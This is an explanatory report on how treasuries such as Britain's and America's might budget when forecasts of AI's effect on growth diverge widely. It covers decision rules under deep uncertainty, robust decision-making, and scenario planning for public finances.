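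*The China Syndrome* by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, the best-known study of the local damage, appeared only in 2013. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an existing US programme, pays for retraining and temporary income support for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The study found that it provided a tiny part of the extra public money that went to the affected places, and that disability benefits rose far more. People who start claiming disability benefits rarely return to work, so the government did little to soften the decline and then paid for its effects.

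Retraining programmes have a mixed record, so an earlier response might have helped only some of these workers. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Chinese competition hit particular towns and industries, while AI may affect office jobs in most cities at once. That would make the damage easier to see, and workers would find it harder to escape by moving. Governments have also had more warning this time. But a treasury that watches only GDP and total employment could miss the damage again, especially if AI raises output while it removes jobs.

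### The cost of tightening too early or too late

Pessimism about growth can lead a government to raise taxes or cut spending when it doesn't need to. The damage depends on the fiscal multiplier, which is the change in output for each pound of tightening. *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), by Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the IMF, found that forecasters had underestimated this damage in European economies after the financial crisis. For each 1% of GDP in planned tightening, growth was about one point lower than forecast.

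Economists still disagree about how much Britain's cuts after 2010 hurt its economy. The OBR says it has found limited evidence that its multipliers for those years were too low, though it describes all such estimates as highly uncertain. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, objects that the OBR's preferred explanation for the weak economy, the eurozone crisis of 2012, is a matter of opinion. Neither side can show what would have happened without the cuts. The European evidence is stronger because it compares many countries, but it comes from a slump when central banks had already cut interest rates close to zero. Tightening budgets during an AI boom, with interest rates high, would probably do less harm.

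Cuts to public investment reduce output more slowly. The OBR estimated in 2024 that raising public investment by 1% of GDP, and keeping it there, would make the economy a little under 0.5% larger after five years and about 2.5% larger after fifty. A government that waits ten years to invest gets those gains ten years later. It can still build the railway or the power line, but an AI industry that needed electricity in the meantime may have gone elsewhere.

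Waiting too long to tighten also costs money. In July 2026 the OBR calculated how much the government would have to improve the primary balance to keep British debt from exceeding 95% of GDP in 2075–76. If the government makes the whole adjustment in 2031–32, it needs an improvement of 3.8% of GDP, about as much as it spends on education. If it phases the adjustment in, the improvement reaches 7% of GDP in the final decade. If it does nothing until the early 2050s, it needs an improvement of about 8%.

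The doubling overstates the cost of delay. A government that starts in 2031–32 saves 3.8% of GDP a year for 45 years, or 171% in total. One that starts around 2051 saves 8% a year for about 25 years, or 200%. The total rises by about a sixth, and most of the increase in the yearly figure comes from spreading the saving over fewer years. People in 2051 would also be about a third richer than in 2031 if income per person grew by 1.5% a year, as the OBR assumes, so they could bear a larger adjustment more easily.

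The OBR gives two reasons to think the true cost is higher. Its figures leave out the effect of rising debt on interest rates, and the longer debt rises, the greater the risk that investors suddenly lose confidence. Waiting would cost far more if growth were slow. If total factor productivity grew by only 0.2% a year, the government would need tax rises or spending cuts worth more than 8% of GDP even if it started at once. If delay raised that figure in the same proportion, the adjustment in the 2050s would be around 17% of GDP, nearly as much as Britain now collects from income tax and National Insurance together.

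### The American assumption of 3% growth

The Trump administration's budget assumes that the economy will grow by 3% a year, against 1.8% in the CBO's baseline. The case for 3% is better than critics usually acknowledge. American productivity has been growing by about 1.8% a year, and a Washington Examiner article cites research suggesting that AI could raise this to 2.7% over the next ten years. Modest growth in the workforce would then bring GDP growth close to 3%. There is a precedent, since productivity grew by about 2.7% a year from 1995 to 2005.

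The US president's economic team expects deregulation and AI to bring faster growth, lower inflation and falling debt, according to *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?*, a 2025 Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times. The team can point to a CBO scenario in which productivity grows half a point faster than in the baseline and debt reaches 113% of GDP by 2055 instead of 156%. JPMorgan thinks AI could affect productivity within seven years, compared with 15 for the internet and 32 for electricity.

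Most economists would still call 3% growth optimistic. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' median forecast for growth to 2029 was 2.5%, or 3.3% if AI advanced rapidly. So 3% is a reasonable forecast for the rapid scenario, but the administration uses it as its central assumption.

The weaker part of the bet is that growth will shrink the deficit. The Examiner article accepts the faster growth but projects that higher interest rates and more expensive health care will outweigh the extra tax. It puts income per person in 2035 at about $110,000 instead of $102,000, but the deficit at 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the health sector is slow to adopt AI, though the CBO's own scenarios show that interest rates also matter a great deal. The Irish Times column notes that if rates rose by a twentieth of a percentage point more each year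 than in the baseline, debt would pass 200% of GDP by 2055.

If growth turns out to be 1.8%, the shortfall will be roughly $3.6 trillion over ten years, by the CBO's 2024 rule of thumb for a 1.2-point difference in productivity growth. The government loses that money only if it cuts taxes or raises spending because it expects the growth.

One safeguard is stronger than in 2001, when the optimistic forecast was in the CBO's own baseline, which Congress used to judge what it could afford. Now the CBO adds only a tenth of a point to annual growth for AI, and the higher forecast is the administration's. A president can still argue for tax cuts by citing 3% growth, but the official cost estimates will show more borrowing.

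### Which mistakes governments can undo

The tax cuts of 2001 were hard to reverse even though they were set to expire at the end of 2010. Unemployment was above 9% by then, and Congress extended the cuts for two years in a package that reduced revenue by $354 billion in 2011 alone. In January 2013 it made most of them permanent. Households had come to expect the lower taxes, and letting the cuts lapse would have looked like a tax rise.

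Britain has also had trouble carrying out planned tightening. The government intends to move from a primary deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 2025–26 to a surplus of 1.5% in 2030–31, which would be the largest surplus since 2000–01. The OBR notes that shocks and policy decisions delayed similar plans under successive governments. If the primary deficit stayed at 1.4%, debt would start on an unsustainable path almost immediately in the early 2030s.

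Extra revenue is much easier to deal with than a shortfall. A government that has taxed too much can cut taxes, pay off debt or start building, and voters seldom object. The people who paid the extra tax do lose, and decision theorists would count that loss as regret, but it is usually small compared with the growth that made the tax unnecessary. If growth ran five points faster than expected, even a tightening of 3.8% of GDP would take less from people than one year of the extra growth gave them.

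That comparison works for a country as a whole but not for people the growth leaves out. If a worker loses her job at 50 and spends five years on a low income, a more generous budget later cannot give her those years back, and evidence from American factory towns suggests that she may not return to work at all. So a treasury has good reason to wait before spending an AI dividend on permanent tax cuts or benefit increases, but much less reason to delay preparing help for people who lose their jobs. Rules and payment systems for temporary income support cost little if nobody claims it, while large training schemes cost money whether or not the job losses come.

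## Choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities

Even a government that knows which budgeting mistakes it can undo still has to decide how much weight to give each possible growth rate, and forecasters have not agreed on those weights.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have separated risk from uncertainty since Frank Knight's work in 1921. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, because she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A decision-maker faces Knightian uncertainty when she can list the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses a broader term, deep uncertainty, for decisions where analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

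AI's effect on the public finances fits all three parts of that definition. Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about whether AI can learn the tasks that Acemoglu calls hard. Dynan and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four budget scenarios because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult". People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how much extra debt a tax cut is worth.

The uncertainty is deeper at the top of the range than at the bottom. The OBR has a record of its own forecast errors since 2010, so it can treat ordinary errors almost as if it knew their probabilities. A treasury has no such record for twenty extra points of growth, and the survey by Karger and colleagues has no scenario that extreme.

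### Why averaging the forecasts fails

An obvious response to disagreement is to average the forecasts. The table below applies the debt formula to four of them, with debt starting at 101% of GDP, interest and ordinary growth both at 4%, and a primary deficit of 2% of GDP. It then averages them, first with equal probabilities and then with higher probabilities for slow growth.

| Extra growth a year, in points | Debt ratio after ten years | Equal chances | Chances leaning towards slow growth |
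|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 116% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 25% | 20% |
| 20 | 28% | 25% | 5% |
| Average extra growth | | 5.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Debt ratio at that average growth | | 74% | 103% |
| Average of the four debt ratios | | 89% | 108% |

The last two rows differ because each further point of growth reduces the debt ratio by less than the one before. Raising extra growth from 0.1 to 3 points lowers the ratio by 26 points, while an equal rise from 17.1 to 20 lowers it by about 5. A treasury that puts average growth into its debt formula will therefore underestimate the expected debt ratio, by 15 points in one column and 5 in the other.

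The average also depends heavily on the least certain number in the table. In the right-hand column, the 5% chance of twenty points contributes one point to the average of 1.8, more than the other three forecasts together. Each 1% chance of twenty points adds 0.2 points, twice Acemoglu's forecast. If two officials put that chance at 1% and 5%, their averages would differ by more than the forecasts of two officials who expected 0.1 and 0.5 points.

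AI Frontiers advises governments against averaging the extremes. Averaging the debt ratios instead of the growth rates removes the arithmetical error, but it still requires probabilities. It also gives 108%, which is not close to any of the four results. With these probabilities, debt has a three-in-four chance of ending at 116% or more.

### Three budgets and four growth rates

Suppose the same treasury is choosing between three plans for the next ten years.

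- Spend the dividend now. The government commits 1% of GDP a year to permanent tax cuts and benefits, starting at once.
- Hold to the cautious baseline. It budgets as though AI will add nothing and gives out nothing extra, whatever happens.
- Take a middle course. It commits 0.5% of GDP a year and reviews the plan after five years. If growth has run at least a point above forecast, it doubles the amount. If not, it keeps paying the 0.5%, because governments find it hard to take benefits back.

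The treasury needs a score to compare the plans. A plan earns one point for each 1% of a year's GDP that it gives out, based on what GDP would have been without AI. It loses two points for each percentage point by which the final debt ratio exceeds 101%. The table shows the scores, with the final debt ratios in brackets. Interest stays at 4% throughout, which makes the fast-growth cases look better than they should.

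| Plan | 0.1 extra points | 0.5 extra points | 3 extra points | 20 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | −48 (130%) | −39 (126%) | 9 (102%) | 30 (33%) |
| Hold | −38 (120%) | −30 (116%) | 0 (94%) | 0 (28%) |
| Middle course | −43 (125%) | −34 (121%) | 9 (100%) | 25 (32%) |

Decision theorists have proposed many rules for reading a table like this one.

| Rule | What the treasury does | Resulting plan |
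|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal chances | Multiplies each score by its probability and adds up | Middle course (−11, against −12 for spending and −17 for holding) |
| Expected value, chances leaning towards slow growth | The same | Hold (−25.3, against −25.6 for the middle course) |
| Maximin | Compares the worst scores and takes the best of them | Hold (−38) |
| Minimax regret | Finds how far each plan falls short of the best plan at each growth rate, and takes the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest | Middle course (5, against 10 for spending and 30 for holding) |
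| Maxmin expected utility | Works out a plan's expected score under every reasonable set of probabilities, and judges it by the lowest | Hold, if the sets include a firm sceptic's |
| Satisficing | Sets minimum standards and accepts a plan that meets them | Middle course, if debt may reach 125% |

Expected value is the standard rule in economics, and it works well when the probabilities are sound. Here the choice between holding and the middle course depends on the 5% chance given to the twenty-point forecast. If that chance were 7%, and the chance of the half-point forecast two percentage points lower, the middle course would have the higher expected value.

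Maximin ignores probabilities. All three plans do worst when growth is slowest, so a treasury following maximin looks only at the first column and would hold even if it were nearly certain of three extra points. Minimax regret counts missed opportunities as well as losses. The largest regret from holding is 30, at twenty points, but minimax regret favours the middle course even without that last column. The largest regret would then be 9 for holding, 10 for spending and still 5 for the middle course.

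Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, models ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg had described this preference in 1961. Most people would rather bet on an urn known to hold 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture of the two, whichever colour they are betting on.

Suppose the treasury consults a sceptic who gives the four growth rates probabilities of 60%, 35%, 5% and zero, and an enthusiast who gives them 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. All three plans do worse on the sceptic's probabilities, and holding does best, at −33. If the sceptic's probabilities were 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% instead, the middle course would do best. The rule is therefore less extreme than maximin, but someone has to decide whose probabilities are reasonable enough to count.

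Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing for choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose the treasury requires debt to stay at or below 125% of GDP at all four growth rates, and the public to receive something if extra growth reaches three points. Spending now would break the debt limit, holding would give the public nothing, and the middle course would narrowly meet both requirements. With a debt limit of 120%, no plan would meet both.

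No rule in the table leads to spending now. Spending now has the best expected score only if the treasury gives a twenty-point effect on growth a higher probability than the 0.1-point and 0.5-point effects combined.

That result depends on the value judgement that a plan should lose two points for each point of extra debt. If the penalty were one point, spending now would equal or beat the other plans at every growth rate, and every rule that uses the scores would lead to it. A finance minister and an opposition spokesman who argue about growth forecasts may really be disagreeing about that penalty.

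### Testing a plan to find where it fails

The rules above pick one plan from a fixed list. Robust decision-making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the research institute RAND, uses a plan's failures to design a better one. A robust plan does acceptably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values. The parties begin with a plan and look for what would make it fail, whereas in conventional analysis they must agree on probabilities before they get a recommendation. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that working this way could repair broken conversations among experts, officials and the public.

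The analysts begin by listing the government's choices, the uncertainties outside its control, the measures of success, and a model that connects them. The treasury in the example might propose the middle course and set a 125% limit on debt after ten years.

A computer then runs the plan through hundreds to millions of possible futures. The treasury might vary how much growth AI adds, when the extra growth starts, how long it lasts, how far interest rates follow it, and how much income moves from wages to profits. Ten values for each of these five uncertainties make 100,000 futures. The analysts don't treat any run as a forecast.

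Next, analysts look for what the failures have in common, usually with a program that reduces thousands of failed runs to a few conditions. The middle course fails, for example, when a boom ends. Suppose AI adds three points to annual growth for five years, then growth returns to 4%, while the average interest rate on the debt is 5% during the boom and 5.5% afterwards. The review in the fifth year finds fast growth, so the spending doubles just as the boom ends, a mistake similar to one Congress made in 2001. Debt reaches 127% of GDP.

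The treasury could then amend the plan by making all the extra money a yearly payment that stops after a year of ordinary growth, with the first decision still at the five-year review. Debt would now reach 123% in the scenario where the boom ends, and 122% instead of 125% with 0.1 extra points of growth. But the benefit would be less dependable for households, and ministers would have to let the payments stop, something Congress was unwilling to do with the 2001 tax cuts when they were due to expire.

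The treasury tests the amended plan against the futures again, and some failures remain however it shares out an AI dividend. If AI adds a tenth of a point to growth and the average interest rate is 5.5% for the whole decade, even holding takes debt to 137% of GDP. To prevent that, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending, and it is better to learn this before arguing about the dividend.

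The analysts bring in probabilities at the end, when they compare the trade-offs and ask how likely a future would have to be for the choice to change. If the only possibilities were half a point and three points, the original middle course would score better than holding once the chance of three points passed about a third. The amended plan would score better than holding once that chance passed about a fifth. Ministers who cannot agree on an exact probability might still agree on whether it is above or below a fifth.

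### Water in Lima, carbon taxes and the federal budget

Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, used these methods with SEDAPAL, the water company that serves Lima, Peru's desert capital. The company was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, treatment plants and desalination plants, costing about $2.7 billion in total. It wanted to meet at least 90% of the city's demand in 90% of months. The existing system barely met this target.

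The team tested the system in 300 futures without assigning them probabilities. Yearly demand in 2040 ranged from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres, compared with 855 million at the time. River flows ranged from 60% below their historical level to 90% above it, because climate models disagreed even about whether rainfall would rise or fall.

Without new projects, the system failed whenever demand passed about 920 million cubic metres, well below the company's own projection of 1,125 million. With all the projects, it met the standard in many more futures, but not when demand was very high or the rivers were very low. The team then looked for cheaper combinations:

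| Projects built | Cost | Where the system meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.24 billion | Demand near the company's projection, with rivers at their historical level |
| 10 | $1.83 billion | Some futures with higher demand or drier rivers |
| 12 | $2.48 billion | The same futures as with 10 |

Two projects made no difference in any of the 300 futures, so the company could postpone them until after 2040 and save about a quarter of the cost, more than $600 million. The team also found a weakness unrelated to climate. Two of the most useful projects needed the cooperation of other authorities. Without them, the company could meet the standard only if demand stayed below its projection, and nearly all the spending on projects beyond a core of six would be wasted. The team recommended reducing demand in that case.

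A treasury could not expect results as clear as these, because economists disagree about how much interest rates move with growth, while engineers know how much water a reservoir holds. The $600 million is also a saving compared with a plan, and nobody will know for years whether the city has enough water in 2040.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate policy study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. They measured each policy's regret under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They found that the tax and subsidies together were preferable if there was at least a moderate chance that climate damage would be severe, and at least a moderate chance that new technology would get cheaper or better understood as more people used it. A government could use that result without settling on exact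 odds for either.

Dynan and colleagues apply the idea to AI and the federal budget by argument, without a computer search. They conclude that policies useful in several scenarios would be especially valuable. Their examples include a small programme to help displaced workers, which Congress could expand if job losses grew, and modest public purchases of shares. They think such policies might cost little if the worst scenarios never came, but they do not estimate the cost. In the example, the middle course costs about five points if growth is slow.

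### Objections to robust planning

A plan can be robust only to the futures that analysts consider. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that too narrow a set of futures is the method's greatest weakness, and advise analysts to include doubtful futures rather than leave out important ones. As an example of knowledge that can limit the set, they suggest that average growth over the 21st century is unlikely to exceed 4% a year. That limit was sensible in 2003, but it would rule out the top of today's range if fast growth lasted. In the budget example, a treasury that considered nothing above one extra point of growth would find holding best in every future and see no reason for a review.

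Adding futures creates a different problem, because counting them implicitly assigns them probabilities. If a treasury tested growth rates spaced evenly from zero to twenty extra points, 95% of its futures would have more than one point of extra growth. Spending the dividend would then succeed in most futures, but only because of the spacing. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that any claim about "most" futures relies on something that behaves like a probability, and that this is hard to avoid.

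It is best to report the conditions in which a plan fails, rather than the share of futures in which it fails. Lima's old system failed when demand exceeded about 920 million cubic metres, however many futures the team had sampled above or below that figure.

Measuring plans by regret has its own flaw, because adding a new plan can change how the existing ones rank. Suppose a minister proposes spending 3% of GDP a year. That plan would score 89 at twenty extra points, so the largest regret would jump from 5 to 64 for the middle course and rise to 59 for spending 1%. Spending 1% would then look better than the middle course, though neither plan had changed. The reckless new plan would look best of all, with a largest regret of about 30. A minister who wanted to spend could therefore get his way by adding a much more expensive plan to the options.

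Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, such as a debt limit, to regret because it doesn't change when someone adds a plan. They also point out that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented involves no regret but is still a catastrophe. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. A fixed standard seems safer for a treasury, although people would still have to agree on the limit. The middle course, for example, passes with a limit of 125% but not 120%.

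The cautious middle course, however, does about five points worse than holding if growth is slow, and about five points worse than spending now if growth is very fast. Lempert and colleagues accept that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur with little to lose may sensibly choose a plan that succeeds in only a few futures. Governments seldom have so little to lose, because their pensioners and bondholders share the losses.

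The analysis also takes time and money, but *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, says case studies show that these methods need not cost more than traditional ones. In Lima, the cautious plan was to build less.

The most basic objection comes from Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that a person can hold about anything. They think the treasury should make its best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy, though he accepts that the evidence does not fix the probabilities. For AI, a Bayesian could start with the survey's chances of 39% for slow progress, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. If these are applied, generously, to 0.1, 0.5 and 3 extra points of growth, the expected values are −29 for holding, −31 for the middle course and −36 for spending now.

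Mogensen and Thorstad set out the usual reply, that a policy which is best on one set of probabilities may be disastrous on others that the evidence allows. In the example, a more specific reply is that the answer is sensitive to the survey's scenarios putting no weight on twenty extra points. If the treasury moved about 9% of the probability from half a point to twenty points, the middle course would beat holding. For the amended plan, with payments that can stop, moving about 3% would be enough to beat holding.

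A Bayesian could accept that calculation and then choose her own probability for twenty points. The survey can help her estimate the chances of slower growth, but she cannot use it to judge whether 3% is too high.

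## What scenarios can do for a finance ministry

A scenario describes one possible future so that a ministry can test its plans against it. Its writers do not have to say how likely that future is. Officials who cannot agree whether the chance of twenty extra points of growth is 1% or 5% can still work out how such growth would affect their budget.

### Forecasts, sensitivity tests, fan charts and scenarios

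Budget offices publish scenarios next to three other tools, and readers often confuse them. The OBR used all four in its October 2026 forecast.

| Tool | How the office makes it | Example from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Chooses the middle of the range it thinks likely | The economy grows by 1% in 2027 |
| Sensitivity test | Changes one input and holds the others still | If the effective tax rate falls by one point, the current budget is £38 billion worse in 2031–32 |
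| Fan chart | Spreads its past errors around the forecast | There is a one-in-five chance that growth in 2027 exceeds 2.25%, and a similar chance that the economy shrinks |
| Scenario | Changes several inputs together, as one story would require | Energy prices stay high for years, and borrowing is £6 billion higher in 2031–32 |

The OBR warns beneath its fan charts for growth and inflation that they are based on past forecast errors, and on the assumption that future errors will be similar, and do not reflect the current level of uncertainty. The growth fan is therefore no wider because of AI. A minister might still take the chart for a full account of the risks, because it comes with probabilities.

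The energy scenario is a better model for thinking about AI because the OBR built it in layers. Higher oil and gas prices alone would add £4 billion to borrowing in 2031–32. If interest rates rose in response, that would add another £11 billion a year on average. If workers then won higher pay, frozen tax thresholds would raise more income tax and cut borrowing by £13 billion in 2031–32. But departments would need £13 billion more that year to buy what they had planned. A sensitivity test on energy prices alone would have missed most of these effects.

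The OBR took its energy prices from the options market, where traders pay for protection against high or low prices. No market prices AI's effect on growth as directly, so an office that wrote an AI scenario would have to choose the numbers itself.

### Where the method came from

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. He called them "scenarios", a word he took from the film industry. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led the work, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that Shell's first scenarios gave managers nothing to act on because they only combined high and low values for obvious unknowns such as the oil price.

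Wack's team then separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Some oil exporters were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output. Avoiding a price shock would have required several unlikely things to happen together. The oil price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and by Wack's account Shell slowed its refinery building sooner than its rivals.

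The Dutch government has used scenarios for longer than most. Its economic planning bureau, the CPB, published four scenarios for the world economy in 1992. In 2015 the CPB and the national environmental agency wrote two for the Netherlands, one with growth of about 2% a year and the other with about 1%. Ministries use both to judge whether large infrastructure projects are worth building. A road that is worth building only with 2% growth is a riskier investment than one that is worth building in both scenarios.

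### How much growth the official scenarios cover

The table shows the slowest and fastest cases in recent sets of scenarios, in percentage points of annual growth relative to each set's own baseline. Some figures are for GDP and others for productivity, but the differences are too small to affect the overall comparison. The IMF's range, from its January 2026 economic outlook, is for AI's possible effect on world growth.

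| Set | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, ten years (2024) | 0.1 slower | None |
| CBO, thirty years | 0.5 slower | 0.5 faster |
| OBR, five years | 0.5 slower | 0.5 faster |
| OBR, fifty years | 1.2 slower | 0.4 faster |
| IMF, medium term | 0.1 faster | 0.8 faster |
| OECD, ten years | 0.4 faster | 1.3 faster |
| Dynan and colleagues, thirty years | 0.5 faster | 1 faster |
| Budget Lab at Yale, to 2030 | Almost no change | About 1.5 faster |

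None of these sets of scenarios goes as high as three extra points of growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues have a scenario with growth of 15% a year, but they model the economy, not the budget. A finance ministry has almost nothing to work from for increases in growth between 1.5 and 13 points.

The CBO has not widened the range of productivity growth it tests as AI has improved. CRFB's *CBO Economic Forecast Sees Major Headwinds Facing Growth* describes projections to 2047 in which productivity grows half a point faster or slower than expected. Projected debt reached 127% of GDP in the fast case and 176% in the slow one. American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report* describes the same half-point test in projections to 2054. The fast case in CBO's 2025 report, *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, is also half a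 point. American productivity growth was more than a point higher for a decade after 1995, so a half-point test would not cover even a repeat of the last technology boom.

All four scenarios in the CBO's 2026 report increase deficits over ten years, by between $166 billion and $379 billion. The largest increase is less than 2% of the $24.4 trillion the CBO expects the government to borrow over that period.

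The UK government's *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) cites a fast-growth OBR scenario from 2024 in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year, one point above the baseline at the time. The fastest rate in the OBR's 2026 scenarios is lower, at about 1.8%. The same report cites estimates that AI alone could add up to 0.8 points a year, twice the gain in its own fast case.

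### Why they stop short

The OBR publishes one central forecast because it has a legal duty to judge whether the government will meet its targets. But the government's fiscal charter also requires it to analyse the risks, so that duty doesn't explain why its other cases stay so close to the central forecast.

The OBR bases its fast long-term productivity scenario on the decades before the financial crisis and its slow one on the years since 2009. Using past growth keeps the office from inventing numbers, but it also limits how fast growth can be in its scenarios. In the best era in the British record, from 1946 to 1973, output per hour grew about 3.75% a year. That is only 2.3 points above today's baseline, so no scenario drawn from British history could exceed the baseline by three points.

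Existing budget models also limit what scenarios can show. The CBO publishes a workbook that lets users enter their own values for productivity, the labour force, interest rates and inflation. It has no entry for the share of income that goes to workers, so users cannot test a boom in which income shifts from wages to profits. The assumption that tax and spending rules stay the same also stops making sense beyond one or two extra points of growth.

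Budget offices may also leave out extreme scenarios because they worry about how others will use the numbers, though they are unlikely to say so. If the CBO published a scenario with five extra points of growth, someone would soon cite it in support of a tax cut. Leaving the scenario out does not remove that risk, because politicians who want a high number can already get one from a bank or a think tank, without the budget office's account of what would have to happen to interest rates and wages.

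Dynan and colleagues leave out several milder scenarios, in which AI adds almost nothing to growth, helps lower-paid workers most, or lets people work shorter hours. They argue that the first would raise no significant new issues for the budget. They cite the economist Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite major inventions. But a budget office whose forecast already assumes some growth from AI, as the OBR's does, also needs a scenario in which AI adds almost nothing.

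### Korinek's proposal and what came of it

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, Korinek (2023) proposed that governments cover the whole range of forecasts by preparing for three futures. In one, AI automates some work and people move to better jobs, as they did after earlier inventions. In the other two, AI learns to do all human work, within twenty years in one and within five in the other. He gave each of the three more than a 10% chance.

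Two of the three scenarios in Korinek's model end in full automation, which is possible only if there is a limit to how complex human work can be. Wages rise at first in all three because labour is still scarce, but in the two with full automation they collapse as machines come close to doing all the work. A finance ministry therefore could not conclude from rising wages that it was in the mild scenario.

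He asked governments to test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against each future and repair what failed. Standing teams of experts would revise the odds of each future as evidence came in. He also suggested programmes that start small and can grow, such as a very low basic income.

Three years later, budget offices have taken up little of this. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a presentation at the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains government officials, uses the same three scenarios but shortens the fastest to between three and five years. The British government's science office wrote five AI scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints, but they cover safety, jobs and regulation, not tax and spending. Dynan and colleagues come closest, estimating how four scenarios would affect the federal budget. Douglas Elmendorf, a co-author and former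 CBO director, told the news service The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

### Five scenarios for a budget

A usable set of scenarios has to be small enough for ministers to remember and wide enough that the ministry's budget plans fail in at least one of them. The set below covers ten years and varies growth, the share of income that goes to workers, interest rates and timing, all relative to the ministry's existing forecast.

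| Scenario | Extra growth a year | Workers' share of income | Interest rates | Budget lines it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | None, and any AI gain already in the forecast disappears | Steady | Down one point after a fall in share prices | Corporation tax, capital gains tax, funded pensions |
| Slow and shared | 0.5 points from the first year | Steady | Up half a point | Public sector pay, health, departmental budgets |
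| Late boom | None for five years, then 3 points | Steady | Up 1.5 points from the first year | Debt interest, bonds that fall due early |
| Owners' boom | 3 points from the third year | Down 10 points by the tenth year | Up 3 points | Income tax, payroll tax, pension contributions, unemployment benefits |
| Take-off | 1 point at first, over 15 by the tenth year | Halves | Up sharply, by an amount nobody can estimate | Income support for people without wages, tax collection from companies |

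The ministry attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and doesn't call any of them the baseline, because its forecast already serves that purpose. Korinek called his twenty-year scenario the baseline, which invites readers to treat it as the forecast. Similarly, planners often avoid sets of three scenarios because people settle on the middle one.

Budget offices already test something close to "slow and shared". In the late boom, lenders may raise interest rates years before the growth that is supposed to cover the higher borrowing costs. The owners' boom combines a strong economy with a weak tax base. A country without large AI companies should test a harsher version of the owners' boom, with half a point of growth and the same fall in the workers' share of income, because much of the profit would arise abroad.

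In a take-off scenario, with the economy growing by 17% a year, no treasury can forecast its revenue, so a debt ratio for the tenth year would be meaningless. Officials can still use the scenario to ask whether the benefits office could pay several million new claimants within a few months, and whether the tax authority could collect tax from companies with almost no employees.

The OBR's layers show why each scenario should change several things at once. Its sensitivity tests are valid only for small changes, so take a small version of the owners' boom in which growth is half a point faster from 2027–28. By 2031–32 the current budget would be about £45 billion better. Suppose interest rates also rise by a point, which costs £16 billion. Then let wages lose ground to profits at the pace in the OBR's AI test, about 0.44% of GDP a year. After five years, 2.2% of GDP is taxed at 27% instead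 of 46%, which costs another £16 billion:

45 − 16 − 16 = 13

Less than a third of the gain is left. The £13 billion is rough, because adding separate tests together ignores how they affect one another. But a minister who saw only the first number would think there was three times as much to spend.

### Signs of which future is arriving

Scenarios are more useful if officials know what evidence to watch. Korinek lists four kinds: tests of what AI can do, investment in it, its use across the economy, and finally productivity and jobs. AI Frontiers adds more specific tests, based on pay. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and electricians' pay does not, AI is probably doing only the easy tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is probably starting to do the hard tasks too.

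| Indicator | What to look for | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI systems | Success at long and hard-to-judge work | Days after a model's release |
| Surveys of firms | Use spreading into health care and other regulated industries | Weeks |
| Monthly tax receipts | Income tax falling behind corporation tax | About three weeks |
| GDP, wages and profits | Faster growth and a falling workers' share | One to three months, with revisions for years |
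| Output per worker by industry | Gains moving from firms that make AI to firms that use it | About three months |
| Pay by occupation | Narrowing gaps between easy and hard work | About six months in Britain and a year in the United States |
| Research results | More patents or successful drug trials for each researcher | Years |

The earliest indicators are the least closely tied to the budget. A new AI model can pass a test years before firms reorganise around it, and money invested in data centres may never earn a return. Tax receipts are the best compromise, since they arrive quickly and are what the ministry needs. But a stock market boom can inflate them, as one did in America in the late 1990s.

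Current British data show how hard it is to tell whether an AI boom has begun. The OBR reports that 30% of businesses used some form of AI in September 2026, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication has grown by 7.6% a year since late 2024, against 1.3% in the period before. In professional and scientific services it went from falling to growing by 3.7%. An early AI boom would produce this pattern. But productivity growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI should matter less for now, and was close to zero in finance, where AI should matter more.

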